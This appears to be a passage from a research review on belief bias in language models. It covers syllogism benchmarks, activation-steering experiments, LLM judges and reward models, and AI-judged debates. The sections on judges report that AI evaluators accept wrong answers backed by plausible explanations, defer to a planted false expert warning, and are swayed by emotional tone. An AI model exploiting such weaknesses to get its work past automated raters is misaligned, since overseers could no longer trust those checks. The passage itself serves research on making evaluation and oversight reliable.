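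Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten publicly downloadable models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Their syllogisms covered all 64 combinations of premises and used categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. The models either answered "valid" or "invalid" immediately or wrote out their reasoning first. The table shows the percentage of arguments that Qwen2.5-32B, one of the larger models, accepted, alongside the 1983 averages.

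| Problem | Students, 1983 | Model answering at once | Model reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 89 | 100 | 99 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 56 | 61 | 93 |
| Invalid, believable | 71 | 33 | 13 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 10 | 2 | 0 |

On average across valid and invalid arguments, a believable conclusion raised acceptance by 47 percentage points for the students, 35 for the model when it answered immediately and 10 when it reasoned first. Across the ten models, this effect ranged from 6 to 42 points when they answered immediately and from about −1 to 15 when they reasoned first.

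This difference matters for training because many automated raters don't write out their reasoning. A reward model, for example, is typically a language model that produces a single score instead of text (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*). Bertolazzi and colleagues did not test reward models, but their results suggest that a model that can avoid belief bias by reasoning may still show it when it scores answers directly.

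### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models released in 2024 and 2025. They started with 40 syllogisms and made three more versions of each by replacing the categories with nonsense words, reversing the order of the premises, or both. On average, the models were right 82 percent of the time and scored 10.8 points higher on no-conflict problems than on conflict problems. Four models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were right at least 99 percent of the time and had a gap of less than 2 points. The largest gap was 47 points, for the small model Llama 3.2 3B.

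Much of the average gap probably has nothing to do with belief. The benchmark counts every nonsense conclusion as unbelievable, so 64 of the 84 invalid arguments are no-conflict problems, but only 18 of the 76 valid ones are. A model that rejected every argument would be right on 78 percent of no-conflict problems and 26 percent of conflict problems, and would seem to have a belief bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only about 16 percent of valid arguments and 2 percent of invalid ones. Those rates would produce a gap of about 43 points even if believability had no effect on its answers.

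By the same calculation, an average of about 4 of the 10.8 points can be attributed to belief across all 14 models. The true effect on everyday arguments could be larger, because half of the problems used nonsense words and could not reveal belief bias.

Poddar and colleagues asked the models only about validity, but also scored each answer by whether the conclusion was believable, counting "correct" as "believable". The best models scored only about 52 percent on this measure, so the researchers concluded that these models excel at logic but struggle to judge plausibility. But a model that judged validity perfectly would score 51 percent, because validity and believability agree on 82 of the 160 problems.

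*BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 5,000 valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini accepted 99.7 percent of them as valid, and its older GPT-4o accepted 79.5 percent. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, accepted 98.8 percent at medium reasoning effort but only 69.2 percent at the minimum.

The correct answer to every problem in this benchmark is "yes", so a model that accepted everything would get a perfect score, and one that tended to say "no" would score badly even without belief bias. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, accepted 7 percent of the problems. On NeuBAROCO, another set of conflict problems, it was right 61 percent of the time. The 7 percent score may therefore reflect a general tendency to say "no", or the wording of the problems, as well as belief bias.

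A 2026 competition, SemEval Task 11, combined accuracy and bias in one score. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the formula, in which CE is the content effect:

Score = Accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

If both quantities are in percentage points, a system with 95 percent accuracy scores 95 when it has no content effect, but 56 when the effect is one point. A few answers can therefore change the ranking. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score on the first part of the competition with a program that identified each syllogism's form, with some help from a language model, and then looked up whether that form is valid. This works well for syllogisms, but most arguments that raters see don't have a form to look up.

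On plain syllogisms, the strongest models of 2025 showed almost no belief bias when they could reason before answering. The effect is probably at least as small in the leading models that have since replaced them. Other tasks may still reveal a bias. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise their beliefs when they receive contrary evidence, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Qwen3-32B had almost no bias on one of the two reasoning types when extended reasoning was switched on.

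### Validity and plausibility inside a model

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each representing the text as a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations just before a model gave its answer. For each layer, they subtracted the average for arguments the model labeled invalid from the average for arguments it labeled valid. They treated the difference, which is a direction in the space of possible activations, as the model's representation of validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, by asking the model whether single statements such as "all evergreens are pines" were true.

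To check that the validity and plausibility directions affected the answers, the researchers added them to or subtracted them from the activations as the model ran, a method called steering. In the later layers of Qwen2.5-32B, steering with the validity direction reversed nearly all the model's judgments of validity, and steering with the plausibility direction reversed nearly all its judgments of plausibility.

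The validity and plausibility directions were also similar. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, their similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models that the paper describes in most detail. The validity direction was much less similar to the directions for whether a request is harmless and whether one category includes another (between −0.17 and 0.13). In some later layers, steering with the direction for either validity or plausibility could also reverse most judgments of the other.

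This is good evidence that the two judgments share some mechanisms, but it doesn't establish which ones. "Valid" and "true" both express approval, so the common direction might represent a general readiness to approve. In that case, steering along it would resemble lowering a response threshold. A comparison with other kinds of approval, such as judging a sentence to be grammatical, would help show whether the direction is that general.

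Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect was about 5.6 points larger for each 0.1 increase in the similarity between a model's representations of validity and plausibility (p = .017). However, reasoning before answering greatly reduced the content effect without significantly changing the similarity. A model's representations of validity and plausibility can therefore be similar even when plausibility has little effect on its judgments of validity.

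Finally, the researchers tried to remove the bias. They took a model's average activations when judging validity, subtracted its average when judging plausibility, and added 1.5 times the difference to its activations while it judged syllogisms. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 35 points to 7, but accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 percent. These figures imply that accuracy rose from about 64 to 79 percent on conflict problems and fell from about 99 to 86 percent on no-conflict problems. The researchers chose the layer that gave the best results, so the intervention might work less well on new problems.

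Kim, Valentino and Freitas studied the components of language models that carry out syllogistic reasoning. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) summarises their work as showing that models learn ways of reasoning that do not depend on content, but that these are entangled with knowledge of the world.

### Models as judges

Cai and colleagues asked 14 models that can read images to judge answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. They sometimes gave the models only the answer and sometimes included an explanation supporting it.

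The judges rejected 42 percent of wrong answers and 23 percent of right ones without explanations, but 30 percent and 13 percent when given a plain explanation. Their threshold for accepting an answer fell by 0.39 standard deviations on average, with no clear change in d′. Accuracy fell by less than two points, because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Researchers find much the same pattern when people judge syllogisms with believable conclusions, but here the explanation caused it. Even when a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36 to 39 percent of the time when given a plausible explanation, compared with 10 percent when the added text did not support the answer.

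Letting a judge gather its own evidence may not solve the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two AI judges checking whether another system had moved the contents of a database correctly. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but one had also been shown a false warning presented as an expert's opinion, and it marked the work as a failure. This is closer to deference than to belief bias, because the judge's expectation came from the warning.

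Lukassen and colleagues tested whether a judge notices bad reasoning behind a right answer. They took pairs of responses that both reached the right answer and added an error to the reasoning in the better one. A judge should then switch to the other response. Because both responses reach the same conclusion, the test does not measure whether the judge favours believable conclusions. To measure that, researchers would also need sound and flawed arguments for wrong answers, as in the four kinds of problem from 1983.

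The study mainly tested typed decision models, a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Lukassen and colleagues ran twelve tests on eight of these models, and each model was biased in three to eight of the tests. The decision models were more biased than ordinary language models from 2026, but also 37 times cheaper. Emotional tone had the largest effects. When the researchers rewrote the better response to sound emotional, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 percent.

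### AI judges of debates

Both debate studies that measured people's prior beliefs also used AI judges. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge debates about COVID-19 while playing one of their human judges, with the same age, politics and beliefs about the virus. GPT-4o was right 78.5 percent of the time with these personas and 69.8 percent without them, while people were right 70.1 percent of the time. Accuracy with personas was 77.3 percent when the debaters did not know the judge's persona, so adapting arguments to the judge's beliefs made little difference.

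It is not clear why the personas helped. In debates, they did not make GPT-4o's verdicts more like those of the people it was imitating. The model agreed with those people on 66 percent of claims with a persona and 68 percent without one. So a persona can change a model's judgments without making them match those of a person with the same beliefs. GPT-4o was both judge and debater, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a weaker model can judge a stronger one.

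Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters and other models as the judges. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after a debate, when the judges had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
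| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

The improvement for GPT-5.2 was significant (p = .044), as was the decline for the small model Gemma 3 4B (p < .01). The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 fell just short of significance (p = .068). Most of the larger models answered most questions correctly before the debate, so it had less room to improve their accuracy than people's, which started at 41 percent.

Carro and colleagues also imitated prior beliefs by including a right or wrong general belief about each topic in the judges' instructions. With the wrong belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1 percent before a debate to 8.1 percent afterwards. With the right belief, it rose from 91.4 to 93.4 percent. The gap between the two grew from 78 points to 85, whereas debate had narrowed the corresponding gap among people from 42 points to 26. But Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5 to 20.2 percent when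 given the wrong belief.

Holding a belief is different from following an instruction to express one. The judges had instructions to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, but to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a judge might stick with a wrong answer because it was following the first instruction. Claude Sonnet 4 was much more accurate without these instructions, which suggests that it often knew the right answer.

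Increasing the number of AI judges on a panel from three to seven made no significant difference to accuracy, which is unsurprising when all of them are copies of the same model. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels with a mix of models and personas from 58 to 64 percent, but it didn't help when every judge was Claude Sonnet 4. The experiment doesn't show whether the different models or the different personas accounted for the gain.

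### Debaters with beliefs of their own

The debaters may also have beliefs. In an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their views on 300 moral and other contentious questions. They asked each question several times and in different words, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. The models then debated these questions, arguing sometimes for their own view and sometimes against it, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

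All four models won debates more often when they argued for what they believed. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without being told who wrote them, it rated those that went against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant.

The researchers suggest that arguing against one's beliefs may lead to more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in people. Belief bias in the judge could also explain the results. Models trained on similar text probably share many opinions, so a debater arguing for its own view would often be arguing for the judge's view too, and might win with a weaker argument. The judge chose the same side of a question in 78 to 86 percent of repeated trials, although the debaters and their arguments changed, and the researchers thought the judge's prior beliefs had played a substantial role. To test this, they would need to ask the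 judge for its view before each debate and check whether debaters still have an advantage when they share a belief that the judge rejects.

### Similar errors and different causes

Models and people differ more in their errors than the overall effect of believability suggests. In a 1983 study, validity raised students' acceptance of conclusions by 18 percentage points when the conclusions were believable and by 46 when they were unbelievable. When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, the differences were about 68 and 59 points. Validity had a larger effect for believable conclusions in nine of the ten models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested, and about the same effect for both kinds in the tenth.

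This is the reverse of the logic-by-belief interaction, and it does not seem to result only from using raw percentages. For Qwen3-14B, d′ was also higher for believable conclusions (about 3.3) than for unbelievable ones (about 2.2). Differences between these syllogisms and those of 1983 may explain some of the contrast. But most theories of belief bias try to explain why people seem to reason better about conclusions they disbelieve, a pattern these models did not show.

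A model's written reasoning is not clearly equivalent to slow Type 2 processing, although both can reduce belief bias. The evidence for Type 2 processing in people comes largely from its dependence on working memory, and researchers have not shown that models have a comparable limit. Some results from the Japanese benchmark also fit the comparison poorly. Qwen3-32B accepted 99.6 percent of the valid arguments with its extended reasoning switched off. When Nguyen and colleagues retested GPT-4o on 100 problems it had got wrong, it solved 87 when told to reason step by step, 65 when asked more politely, and 5 when asked the original question again. Polite wording adds no information about logic, so GPT-4o's earlier mistakes probably did not come from a lack of ability.

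Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from the text on which models are trained. Most valid arguments in that text also have true premises, so it contains few valid arguments for false conclusions, and a model may learn to treat plausibility as a sign of validity. People might learn the same association from everyday arguments, where it is often useful, so people and models could make similar mistakes through different processes. Researchers could test the explanation based on training text by training a model on many valid arguments with false premises and checking whether its directions for validity and plausibility become less similar as its content effect shrinks.
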